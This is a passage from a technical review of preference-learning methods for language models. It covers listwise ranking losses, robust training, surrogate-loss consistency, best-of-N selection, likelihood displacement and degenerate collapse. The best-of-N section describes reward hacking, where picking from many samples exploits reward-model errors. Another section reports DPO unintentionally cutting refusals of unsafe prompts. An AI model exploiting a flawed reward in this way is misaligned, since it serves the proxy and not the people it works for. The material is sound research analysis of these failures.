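| Plackett–Luce, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ, one pair | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Changing the loss on single pairs from DPO's to Mallows-RMJ raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.5 points, and moving from pairs to top-two rankings added another 4.3, so most of the gain came from the choice model rather than the longer rankings. Correcting for length removed nearly all of the gain over DPO, and SimPO, a pairwise method, had the highest length-controlled win rate at 44.2%. On Gemma-2-9B-it, Mallows-RMJ with top-two rankings had a higher raw win rate than DPO but a lower length-controlled win rate. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it led on both, though SimPO did better on Arena-Hard.

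With five responses per prompt, the win rate was 51.2% when training used only the best response, 53.0% for the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the top four, which is a full ranking. *Beyond Pairwise* suggests that the lower ranks are harder to tell apart and so add noise. The pattern fits that explanation, but each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. One reward model produced all the rankings, so the experiments also provide little evidence about people who disagree with one another.

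### Distributionally robust Plackett–Luce training

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* keeps the Plackett–Luce loss and prepares for errors in the recorded ranking. It allows an imaginary adversary to move a share $\rho$ of the probability from the recorded ranking to any others, and minimises the loss under the worst such change. Searching every ranking would be slow, but the worst one is always the reverse of the model's current order. The robust loss is therefore

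$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{reverse of the model's order}).$$

For scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a correct recorded ranking, the two losses are 1.16 and 7.16, so the combined loss is 1.46 when $\rho = 0.05$. The second term grows as the scores spread out, which stops the model from becoming too confident. With two responses that annotators always rank the same way, the score gap that minimizes the loss is $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9, instead of infinity. Training with the ordinary logistic loss would produce the same gap if 5% of the labels were wrong.

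The method doesn't identify which rankings are wrong. If the recorded ranking is the exact reverse of the model's order, the two terms are identical and the loss trains on the suspicious label at full strength. The method also treats disagreement as error around one correct ranking, so it can't represent groups who want different things.

The offline experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt, and corrupted some of the training rankings. "Near-tie" errors swapped the two neighbours with the closest ratings, and "top-rank" errors moved a lower response into first place. The measure was Kendall's τ on clean rankings, which is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one when there are no ties. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

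| Training labels | DPO, one pair | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie errors in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank errors in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With $\rho = 0.05$, the robust loss beat plain Plackett–Luce in every corrupted condition on both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B, but did worse on clean labels. Most of the gains were under 0.02. The largest, 0.043, came when every training ranking had the wrong response on top, and it raised pairwise accuracy only from about 55% to 57%. With $\rho = 0.10$, the robust loss did worse than plain Plackett–Luce in nine of the ten conditions across the two models, so misjudging the amount of noise can hurt performance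 more than the method would otherwise improve it. The DPO baseline trained on one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, so its lower scores on Qwen3-8B reflect less data as well as a different loss.

In the online experiments, the policy wrote two or four responses to each prompt during training, and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. For Qwen3-8B without the robust term, using four responses instead of two lowered the win rate from 25.0% to 23.8%. With $\rho = 0.05$, the win rate was 27.7% for two responses and 28.9% for four, so the robust term contributed more than the longer lists. The best value of $\rho$ by this measure was 0.02 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger one, and the paper lists the need to tune $\rho$ as a limitation.

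## Why can a ranker win most comparisons and still fail at its task?

Pairwise accuracy gives every misordered pair the same weight, even though some errors do more damage than others. Suppose five responses to a prompt, A to E, have true values of 10, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Scorer X swaps the top two, and scorer Y reverses the bottom three.

| Scorer | Order | Pairwise accuracy | Value of top pick | NDCG |
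|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | B, A, C, D, E | 9 of 10 (90%) | 3 | 0.81 |
| Y | A, B, E, D, C | 7 of 10 (70%) | 10 | 0.98 |

(NDCG here uses the true values as gains and base-2 logarithms for the discounts. The exponential gains $2^{\psi}-1$ would lower X's figure to 0.64.)

Picking one of the five at random would give an average value of 3.2, so Scorer X, despite its 90% accuracy, does slightly worse at best-of-five than random choice.

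An NDCG of 0.81 also makes X look better than it is, because a random order of these responses averages 0.71 and the worst possible order still gets 0.51. The lowest possible score rises as the list gets longer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) prove in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* that NDCG with the usual logarithmic discount tends to 1 for every scorer as the list grows, although it still distinguishes better scorers from worse ones. NDCG is therefore more useful for comparing scorers on the same lists than as an absolute score.

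Pairwise accuracy weights all ten pairs equally. X's one mistake lowers its accuracy by a tenth, even though it loses 7 units of value. Y's three mistakes lower its accuracy by three tenths, even though a user who takes its top pick loses nothing.

Pairwise accuracy ignores where in the ranking an error occurs. Reversing the top two responses is enough to displace the best one, however long the list. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so a scorer can order over 99% of them correctly and never pick the best response. Another scorer can always pick the best response, reverse the order of the other fifteen, and have a pairwise accuracy of 12.5%.

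The size of the quality gap matters too. If B were worth 9.9, X's mistake would lose 0.1 in value instead of 7, and its accuracy would still be 90%. But misjudging a large gap does little harm in an unimportant position. If the values were 12, 10, 3, 2 and 1 and a scorer swapped the second and third responses, it would misjudge a gap of 7, but its top pick would be right and its NDCG would be 0.96.

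A fourth cause, which the example doesn't show, is that the pairs used to train or test a scorer may not resemble the candidates it later has to choose between. Pukdee and colleagues stress that good chosen responses aren't enough, because the learned reward also depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. A scorer that has only seen good answers paired with bad ones may learn to recognise off-topic or broken text. It could then get every similar test pair right and still be unable to tell A from B. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly argues that benchmark accuracy can mislead when it is measured on other models' outputs, because reinforcement learning applies a reward model only to the current policy's outputs.

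Best-of-N comparisons get harder as N grows, since the best candidate must then be picked from several strong ones. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that GPT-5's accuracy was 94.1% on pairs with large quality gaps and 66.3% on pairs with small ones.

### The same example under different losses

Switching to a listwise loss doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each scorer gives scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the responses in its own order. The losses against the true order are then:

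| Loss | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | 2.75 | 5.75 |
| Plackett–Luce | 2.36 | 4.61 |
| Softmax, targets proportional to value | 1.51 | 1.33 |

The Plackett–Luce loss is lower for X, just as the pairwise loss is. It weights every stage equally and ignores the size of the gaps, so Y's mistakes at the third and fourth stages outweigh X's mistake at the first. The softmax loss is lower for Y because its target gives A 62.5% of the weight. (Lambda weights also favour Y, with a loss of 2.60 compared with 4.28 for X.)

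All of these losses are lower still for a scorer that gets the whole order right. The differences between the losses matter when a model has to make some mistakes to avoid others, either because it is too limited to fit every pair or because the judgements conflict.

### Consistent surrogates

The theory of surrogate losses sets aside the first of those difficulties by assuming unlimited data and a model that can give any response any score. Under these assumptions, a training loss is a consistent surrogate for the target metric if minimising the loss also gives the best possible value of the metric for every possible distribution of judgements.

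*The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) studies this question for pairwise disagreement, the metric closest to pairwise accuracy. Let $w_{ij}$ be the average weight of the judgements in favour of response $i$ over response $j$. An order's expected disagreement is the sum of $w_{ij}$ over all pairs in which it puts $j$ above $i$.

Finding the order that minimises this sum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every long list. Convex losses can usually be minimised efficiently. Duchi and colleagues conclude that no such loss can be consistent for pairwise disagreement unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For five responses the search is easy, since there are only 120 orders to check.

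Their second result is more surprising because it covers cases where the best order is obvious. They call the data low-noise if, whenever the judgements favour $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$, the margin for $i$ over $k$ is at least the sum of the other two margins. This rules out cycles and makes the direct comparison of $i$ with $k$ reinforce the other two. Duchi and colleagues prove that losses of the form

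$$\sum_{i,j} h(Y_{ij})\,\phi(s_i-s_j),$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is the weight that one judgement gives to $i$ over $j$ and $h(0)=0$, are inconsistent even on low-noise data, whatever convex function $\phi$ one chooses. The logistic and hinge losses both have this form. Losses that demand a larger margin for a stronger preference fail too.

The following comparisons show how the logistic loss can go wrong:

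| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first response |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 6 |
| B and C | 10 | 9 |
| A and C | 100 | 60 |

A beats B by 2 wins, B beats C by 8, and A beats C by 20, so the data are low-noise. The order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair and contradicts 45 judgements, the fewest possible. But the logistic loss is lowest at scores of about 0.49 for A, 0.87 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first and contradicts 47 judgements. The hundred comparisons between A and C keep A's score only a little above C's. B's nine wins out of ten against C push its score much further above C's, and there are too few comparisons between A and B to put A back on top. More data in the same proportions would give the same scores.

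Putting B first is defensible, since its average win rate is 65% and A's is 60%. It is wrong only if the aim is to minimise pairwise disagreement, and a loss that is unsuitable for that metric may suit another.

Changing the convex loss doesn't solve the problem if the model still produces one score per response. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, prove that a convex surrogate for pairwise disagreement over $r$ items requires learning a number of real-valued functions that grows at least in proportion to $r^2$. Intuitively, the expected disagreement depends on the average preference for each of the $r(r-1)/2$ pairs, and $r$ scores can't carry all that information. A model that outputs a preference for every pair can carry it, but finding the best order from those preferences is still NP-hard.

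### What complete data make possible

NDCG is easier to optimise than pairwise disagreement if each judgement grades the whole list. Different judges may give different grades, so let $g_i$ be the average over judgements of response $i$'s gain divided by the DCG of that judgement's ideal order. The expected NDCG of an order is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(1+\tau(i))}.$$

The best order simply sorts the responses by $g_i$, so one number per response is enough. Duchi and colleagues show that a loss is consistent for NDCG exactly when minimising it puts the scores in this order, and they describe convex losses that do. With the logistic function, one of them is

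$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\text{gain}_i}{Z} \sum_{j \neq i} \log\!\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the DCG of the ideal order. Averaged over judgements, this loss is lowest when $s_i = \log g_i$ plus a constant. At those scores $\sigma(s_i-s_j) = g_i/(g_i+g_j)$, so the upward and downward pushes on each pair cancel.

This loss is pairwise by the usual definition, because each of its terms depends on only two scores. It is consistent for NDCG because it uses graded judgements of the whole list and weights them by the right gains. A listwise loss without those gains, such as Plackett–Luce, is not guaranteed to be consistent for NDCG.

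DCG and NDCG can also require different orders. Suppose 40% of judges give response R a gain of 10 and the others give it 0, while everyone gives S a gain of 1. R has the higher average gain, 4 compared with 1, so it should come first under DCG. NDCG divides each judge's gains by the DCG of that judge's ideal order. The averages are then 0.38 for R and 0.64 for S, so S should come first. The consistency proof that Pu and colleagues cite for the softmax loss concerns DCG. According to Ramaswamy and Agarwal's review of earlier work, no convex loss with one score per item is consistent for mean average precision or expected reciprocal rank, two other web search metrics.

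Complete grades are expensive to collect and can be unreliable. Duchi and colleagues therefore propose combining many partial judgements of the same query into a more complete one before applying the loss. Liu and colleagues used a simple version of this in *LiPO*, where the labels were average win probabilities. This requires several judgements about the same responses, which a search engine gets from repeated queries but a human preference dataset may not have.

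### Why Bradley–Terry fitting still works

These negative results are compatible with the earlier finding that splitting a Plackett–Luce ranking into pairs recovers the true scores, because "consistent" means something different in each case. A consistent estimator has to recover the truth only when its assumed model holds, whereas a consistent surrogate has to work for every distribution of judgements, so a single counterexample proves a surrogate inconsistent.

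If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the order of the true scores agrees with the majority on every pair, so recovering those scores also minimises pairwise disagreement. The 120 comparisons above don't fit the model. A's odds against C are 1.5 to 1 and B's are 9 to 1, so under the model B would beat A at odds of 6 to 1, but A wins 60% of the comparisons between A and B.

Data that follow the Bradley–Terry model never satisfy the low-noise condition when the items have different scores and judges compare every pair equally often. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, A leads B by 46 percentage points and B leads C by 46, so the condition requires A to lead C by at least 92. A leads C by only 76.

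When the logistic loss fails on low-noise data, it is because some pairs appear more often than others. If every pair appears equally often, the loss ranks responses by average wins, which gives the right order on low-noise data. With noisier data, equal frequencies may not be enough. In the near-copy example, adding B′ moved A above C even though 60% of annotators preferred C.

### Best-of-N when pairwise error is low

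A low pairwise error can guarantee good selection under certain conditions, which Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, work out for a single prompt. The N responses come independently from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reward model is $\hat r$, and the true reward is $r^*$. Their measure of the reward model's quality is its pairwise win-rate error,

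$$\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y') - \phi_{r^*}(y,y')\big|,$$

where $\phi_r(y,y')$ is 1 if $y$ has the higher reward, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Without ties, this is one minus pairwise accuracy on pairs that the policy itself generates. They judge a selection method by its win rate, the probability that its response is better than a fresh response from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half a win.

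Let $\pi^*$ be some better policy that one would like to match. Sriraman and Block prove that the win rate of best-of-N falls short of the win rate of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

The first term measures how much the reward model's mistakes hurt performance. It rises with N because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so rare mistakes can become common. The second term measures how much of $\pi^*$'s probability exceeds $M$ times the probability under the reference policy. It falls as N grows because more samples make it easier to find responses that the reference policy rarely writes.

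Suppose the reward model gives its highest scores to a flawed 1% of responses that are really the worst, and orders all the others perfectly. It puts 98% of random pairs in the right order. Best-of-N picks a flawed response whenever the sample contains one:

| N | Picks a flawed response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 10% | 82% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 52% |
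| 256 | 92% | 8% |

With up to about ten samples, the benefit of picking a better ordinary response outweighs the risk of picking a very bad one. But with 256 samples, a scorer that is 98% accurate on pairs almost always picks one of the worst responses. This is a form of reward hacking, in which choosing from more samples exploits errors in the reward model.

Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, no other way of choosing from the same samples and scores can achieve a much higher win rate than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They propose a variant that chooses at random among the top $N/M$ responses instead of always taking the first, and it doesn't deteriorate as N grows. In the example, if the variant chooses from the top tenth, its win rate approaches 86% for large N, because only a tenth of those responses are flawed.

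The guarantee requires the error to be small compared with $1/N$. A reward model with 80% accuracy has an error of 0.2, so $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is 3.2 for 16 samples. Two win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for such a model. The model may still select well if its mistakes don't cluster among the responses it scores highest, but its pairwise error alone can't establish that. The error must also be measured on pairs that the deployed policy generates, not on a benchmark of other models' responses.

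Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high average reward. Suppose the reference policy generates each of the five responses in the opening example equally often. When N is large, scorer X almost always picks B, which has a win rate of 70%, compared with 90% for A. The shortfall in win rate is 20 points whether A is worth 10 or 1,000, but the shortfall in average value is 7 in the first case and 997 in the second.

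Sriraman and Block prefer win rate because developers usually observe quality only through comparisons, which leave the numerical value of a response undefined. This is reasonable for open-ended conversation. If a response is simply right or wrong, the choice matters little, since maximising the win rate also maximises the share of correct answers. But when quality has a meaningful scale, such as money saved or progress on a task, a high win rate can hide a large loss.

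### How well accuracy predicts selection in practice

The largest comparison suggests that benchmark accuracy is a good guide to best-of-N quality, at least when the benchmark tests the top pick. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to find the one acceptable response among four, so guessing scores 25%. They also had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from a single language model on seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Average benchmark score correlated with average best-of-16 performance at 0.87.

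A correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained. The 113 models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, so the figure is less informative for choosing between two strong models. The correlation was weaker for some tests, such as one on following precise instructions. Malik and colleagues found that the benchmark predicted results much less well after reinforcement learning, where the policy changes during training.

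Picking the best response is a stricter test than ordering pairs, as *RMGAP* notes. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports both measures for reward models that judge responses about videos:

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B RM | 77.4% | 50.7% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 74.4% | 46.7% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 74.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B RM | 73.8% | 47.5% |
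| R1-Reward | 68.4% | 44.8% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 67.0% | 36.6% |

Models rank in broadly the same order on pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy, but a small difference in pairwise accuracy does not reliably predict the difference in best-of-N accuracy. Skywork-VL-Reward has the second-highest pairwise accuracy but only the fourth-highest best-of-N accuracy. R1-Reward leads MM-RLHF-Reward by 1.4 points in pairwise accuracy and by 8.2 points in best-of-N accuracy.

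Best-of-N accuracy still counts a near-miss as a complete failure. Landesberg therefore also reports recovery, which is how much of the possible improvement over random choice a scorer achieves. In the opening example, Y's recovery is 100% and X's is −3%.

In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. It agreed with the reference labels on 67.6% of the pairs where both had a preference. Yet it picked the best response for only 31.6% of prompts, and its recovery was 21.0%. These results differ mainly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two thirds of pairs, and the 67.6% excludes those ties. Counting each unresolved tie as half right lowers the figure to 55.2%.

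A second common check, the correlation between scores and labels over all responses, also overstated how well GPT-5 could rank responses to a prompt. The correlation was 0.47 over all responses but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both scores and labels was between prompts, so GPT-5 could do well on the overall measure by recognising which prompts had good responses in general, which doesn't help it choose between responses to the same prompt.

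Asking GPT-5 to directly compare two responses recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful response. Landesberg also found that the gains did not appear in every best-of-four test with a limited number of comparisons.

Mistakes can also do less harm than their number suggests. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score robots' attempts at a task by choosing between two attempts. With two candidates, every reversed pair leads to a wrong choice, so the harm depends on the size of the gap and not on position. Claude Haiku 4.5 ordered 64.9% of pairs correctly. Its recovery would have been about 30% if its mistakes had been unrelated to the gap. Calculated from the reported figures, it was 38%, so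 the mistakes tended to fall on pairs with smaller gaps. GPT-4o ordered 65.0% of pairs correctly and had a recovery of 36%.

A reward model's accuracy is less useful for predicting how well a policy trained against that model will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and policies trained against reward models with similar accuracy could perform differently.

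### Selecting across prompts

A ranker can order the responses to each prompt perfectly and still fail at a task that requires comparing responses to different prompts. For example, a developer filtering training data may want the best 30% of responses from a large collection. The selection then depends on the overall level of each prompt's scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain.

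In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this by training otherwise identical reward models on responses that people had rated from 0 to 4. One version learned both the differences between responses to a prompt and the prompt's average rating. Another learned only the differences. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the differences-only version had higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% compared with 75.3%), but the responses it selected had an average rating 0.118 points lower. A smaller model showed the same pattern.

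They also took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This left the order of responses within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The levels of the scores evidently carried useful information, even in the three models trained on pairwise preferences.

For these six models, errors in ordering the responses to each prompt accounted for little of the remaining shortfall. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated that better choices of how many responses to take from each prompt, with the order unchanged, could raise the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order as well would add only 0.035 to 0.055 points. Raising pairwise accuracy would therefore address the smaller part of the shortfall.

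The missing level also matters when every response to a prompt is bad. Best-of-N then returns the least bad one, and its score doesn't reliably show that it is unacceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, warn that on hard prompts the risk of accepting such a response rises with the number of samples. They add an outside option to the preference data, so that a judge can indicate whether a response is good enough as well as whether it is better than another. This gives the scores a reference point that comparisons between responses lack. Their system generates responses in small batches and stops once one passes a calibrated threshold.

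## Does ranking responses correctly make a model write better ones?

Unlike a scorer, which only has to order existing responses, a policy has to write its own. A preference loss trains the policy on how the probabilities of the listed responses compare, but users judge it by the text it generates. The listed responses usually account for almost none of the probability the policy spreads over all possible responses, so training can put them in the right order while most of the probability goes to text that no annotator has seen.

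Suppose a policy writes response A 10% of the time, response B 5% of the time and something else otherwise. (Real responses are far less probable.) Annotators prefer A, and DPO training with $\beta = 0.1$ could lead to either of two outcomes:

| | A | B | Anything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.693 |
| Outcome 1 | 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.585 |
| Outcome 2 | 2% | 0.1% | 97.9% | 0.585 |

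The odds of A over B rise from 2 to 20 in both cases, so the loss is the same. But in the second case, the policy writes the preferred response a fifth as often as before. A longer ranked list doesn't remove the ambiguity, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change listwise losses either.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that a model that ranks responses more accurately does not necessarily write better ones. They trained policies with IPO's squared loss in two ways. Offline training used a fixed set of compared responses. In online training, the policy wrote new responses as it learned, and a preference model trained on the same fixed set compared them. The offline policies were better at telling which of two responses people preferred, but the online policies wrote better responses,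 as judged by a separate preference model. The two abilities showed little correlation across runs, and larger policies did not close the gap between offline and online training. Offline training worked better when the responses in its fixed set resembled what the starting policy would write.

### Likelihood displacement

The second outcome in the table is an example of likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses become less probable even though the preference loss falls. This often happens in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO and found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both dropped sharply, on test data as well as training data.

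Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to responses that are just as good. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that it can move to responses with the opposite meaning. They trained models on a single prompt that asked for agreement or disagreement in one token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were other spellings of "yes".

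A language model's last layer computes a logit, or score before the softmax, for each token. The logit is the inner product of the token's vector and the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. To widen the gap between two tokens' logits, training moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's logit more than either of theirs.

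For example, imagine that the hidden state is a single number and that the token vectors are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training raises the hidden state. Raising it by 2 adds 2 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 2 from that of "No" and subtracts 4 from that of "Never". If the probabilities were 5%, 85% and 10%, they become 76%, 24% and 0.4%. The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 8.5 to 63, as the loss requires, but the model now usually answers "Yes". (In a real model, the hidden state has thousands of dimensions and the token vectors change too.)

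For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score called CHES. They sum the hidden states over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement.

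Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to refuse more often. Its refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training moved probability from refusals to harmful answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. This worked better than adding a supervised term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

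DPO has improved many models' general performance, so displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary training. For ranked lists, the explanation suggests that using every comparison may cause more displacement, because neighbours in a full ranking are often nearly alike, while the best and worst responses are more likely to differ. Razin and colleagues tested only pairs, however, so it is unclear how much this matters for listwise losses.

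### The 2024 study of ranking accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a trained policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This differs from pairwise accuracy under DPO's implicit reward, which measures change from the reference model. If the reference model was 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, and training reduces this to 10 times, the implicit rewards are in the right order even though the trained model is still more likely to write the rejected response.

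Most of the preference-trained models that Chen and colleagues tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. On UltraFeedback, they counted a ranking as correct only if all four responses were in the right order, which is much harder than ordering a pair. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, four well-known chat models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly, or 53–54% after adjusting for length. They calculated that perfectly optimising the training objective would have given accuracies 19 to 59 percentage points higher.

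They attribute the gap to the reference model. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the perfectly trained policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and 70% agreement, training should multiply the odds of the preferred response by about 4,800. That is enough to correct most moderate errors in the reference model, but real training stops long before the optimum. If the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$ in log-probability, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on it is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. This threshold is 0.31 for $c = 10$ and 0.007 for $c = 50$, which is a plausible value when one response is much longer than the other.

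Chen and colleagues confirmed that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. When they trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of these pairs in the training data by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. It had mostly widened the gap between the preferred and rejected responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

The title of Chen and colleagues' paper overstates the result, because the implicit reward margins grew steadily even where the order of the probabilities did not change. A policy with low ranking accuracy may also still write well, because longer responses tend to be less probable and annotators often prefer them. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

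Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to a baseline's. Early in training, the two rose together. As the policy moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still going down. They suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the writing ability the model gained in pretraining.

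Later work showed that models can learn to rank responses correctly, but that this isn't enough to make them write well. Razin and colleagues distinguish displacement from the failure to correct rankings, since a preferred response can lose probability and still be more probable than the rejected one. *ECHO*, published in October 2026, describes policies that can no longer write even though they rank unseen responses almost perfectly.

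### Near-perfect ranking and collapsed text

In *ECHO*, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of driving decisions. Each list had four responses, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. They used a Plackett–Luce loss without a reference model and scored each response by $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token.

After three passes through the data, the model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists and ordered more than 94% of pairs correctly. But 96% of the text it generated was degenerate, and almost every sample repeated the meaningless token "textt". The accuracy figures come from the model's own probabilities, adjusted for length, so they measure a kind of ranking close to the one Chen and colleagues found missing.

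Li and colleagues traced the collapse to the model's final hidden states. They subtracted the original model's hidden state from the trained model's at each position in a response, then averaged the differences. This average, the common-mode offset, pointed in nearly the same direction for every prompt. Its direction was also similar for chosen and rejected responses, with cosines between 0.83 and 0.996, where 1 means the same direction.

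A ranking loss does little to prevent such a shift. In four runs that collapsed, adding the offset alone to the original model lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 for both chosen and rejected responses, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. The shift does change the loss slightly, because its effect depends on the tokens in each response, but the gradient that opposes it is weak.

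The offset raises the logits of some tokens more than others. Text collapses if one token's logit rises above those of the tokens the original model would have chosen. Li and colleagues divided that token's gain by the lead it had to overcome. In 510 training snapshots, the token never ranked first at most positions while the median ratio was below one. But a ratio above one did not guarantee collapse. It reached 2.75 in Llama-3.2-3B, whose text stayed nearly as fluent as before.

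Several interventions support the claim that the offset causes the collapse:

- Adding the trained offset to an untrained model made the token dominate on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not.
- Removing the part of the offset that favoured that token made the model collapse onto a different one.
- Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits of the collapsed model reduced degenerate responses from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. The repaired model wrote normal text but did not produce the required answer format, which it had never learned.

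The same training made 14 of 17 base models collapse when run for up to six times the original number of steps. Twelve came to favour a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". Llama-3.2-3B did not collapse within six times the original number of steps. Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-mini did not collapse within three times that number, the longest Li and colleagues trained them. Most runs trained small add-on weights, but updating all the parameters of Llama-2-7B led to the same collapse.

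### Which losses cause the collapse?

Collapse is not specific to listwise training. Li and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on pairs from UltraFeedback, where the pairwise form of their loss made the model repeat "Conf". They compared it with DPO and with SimPO, which also averages log-probabilities over tokens and uses no reference model, but requires a margin between the two responses. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, compared each trained model's responses with those of the original model:

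| Loss | Training budget | Stopping gap per token | Held-out pairwise accuracy | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 68% | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 3× | 42 | 71% | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 67% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 3× | 2.4 | 76% | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 63% | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 64% | 1% | 66% |

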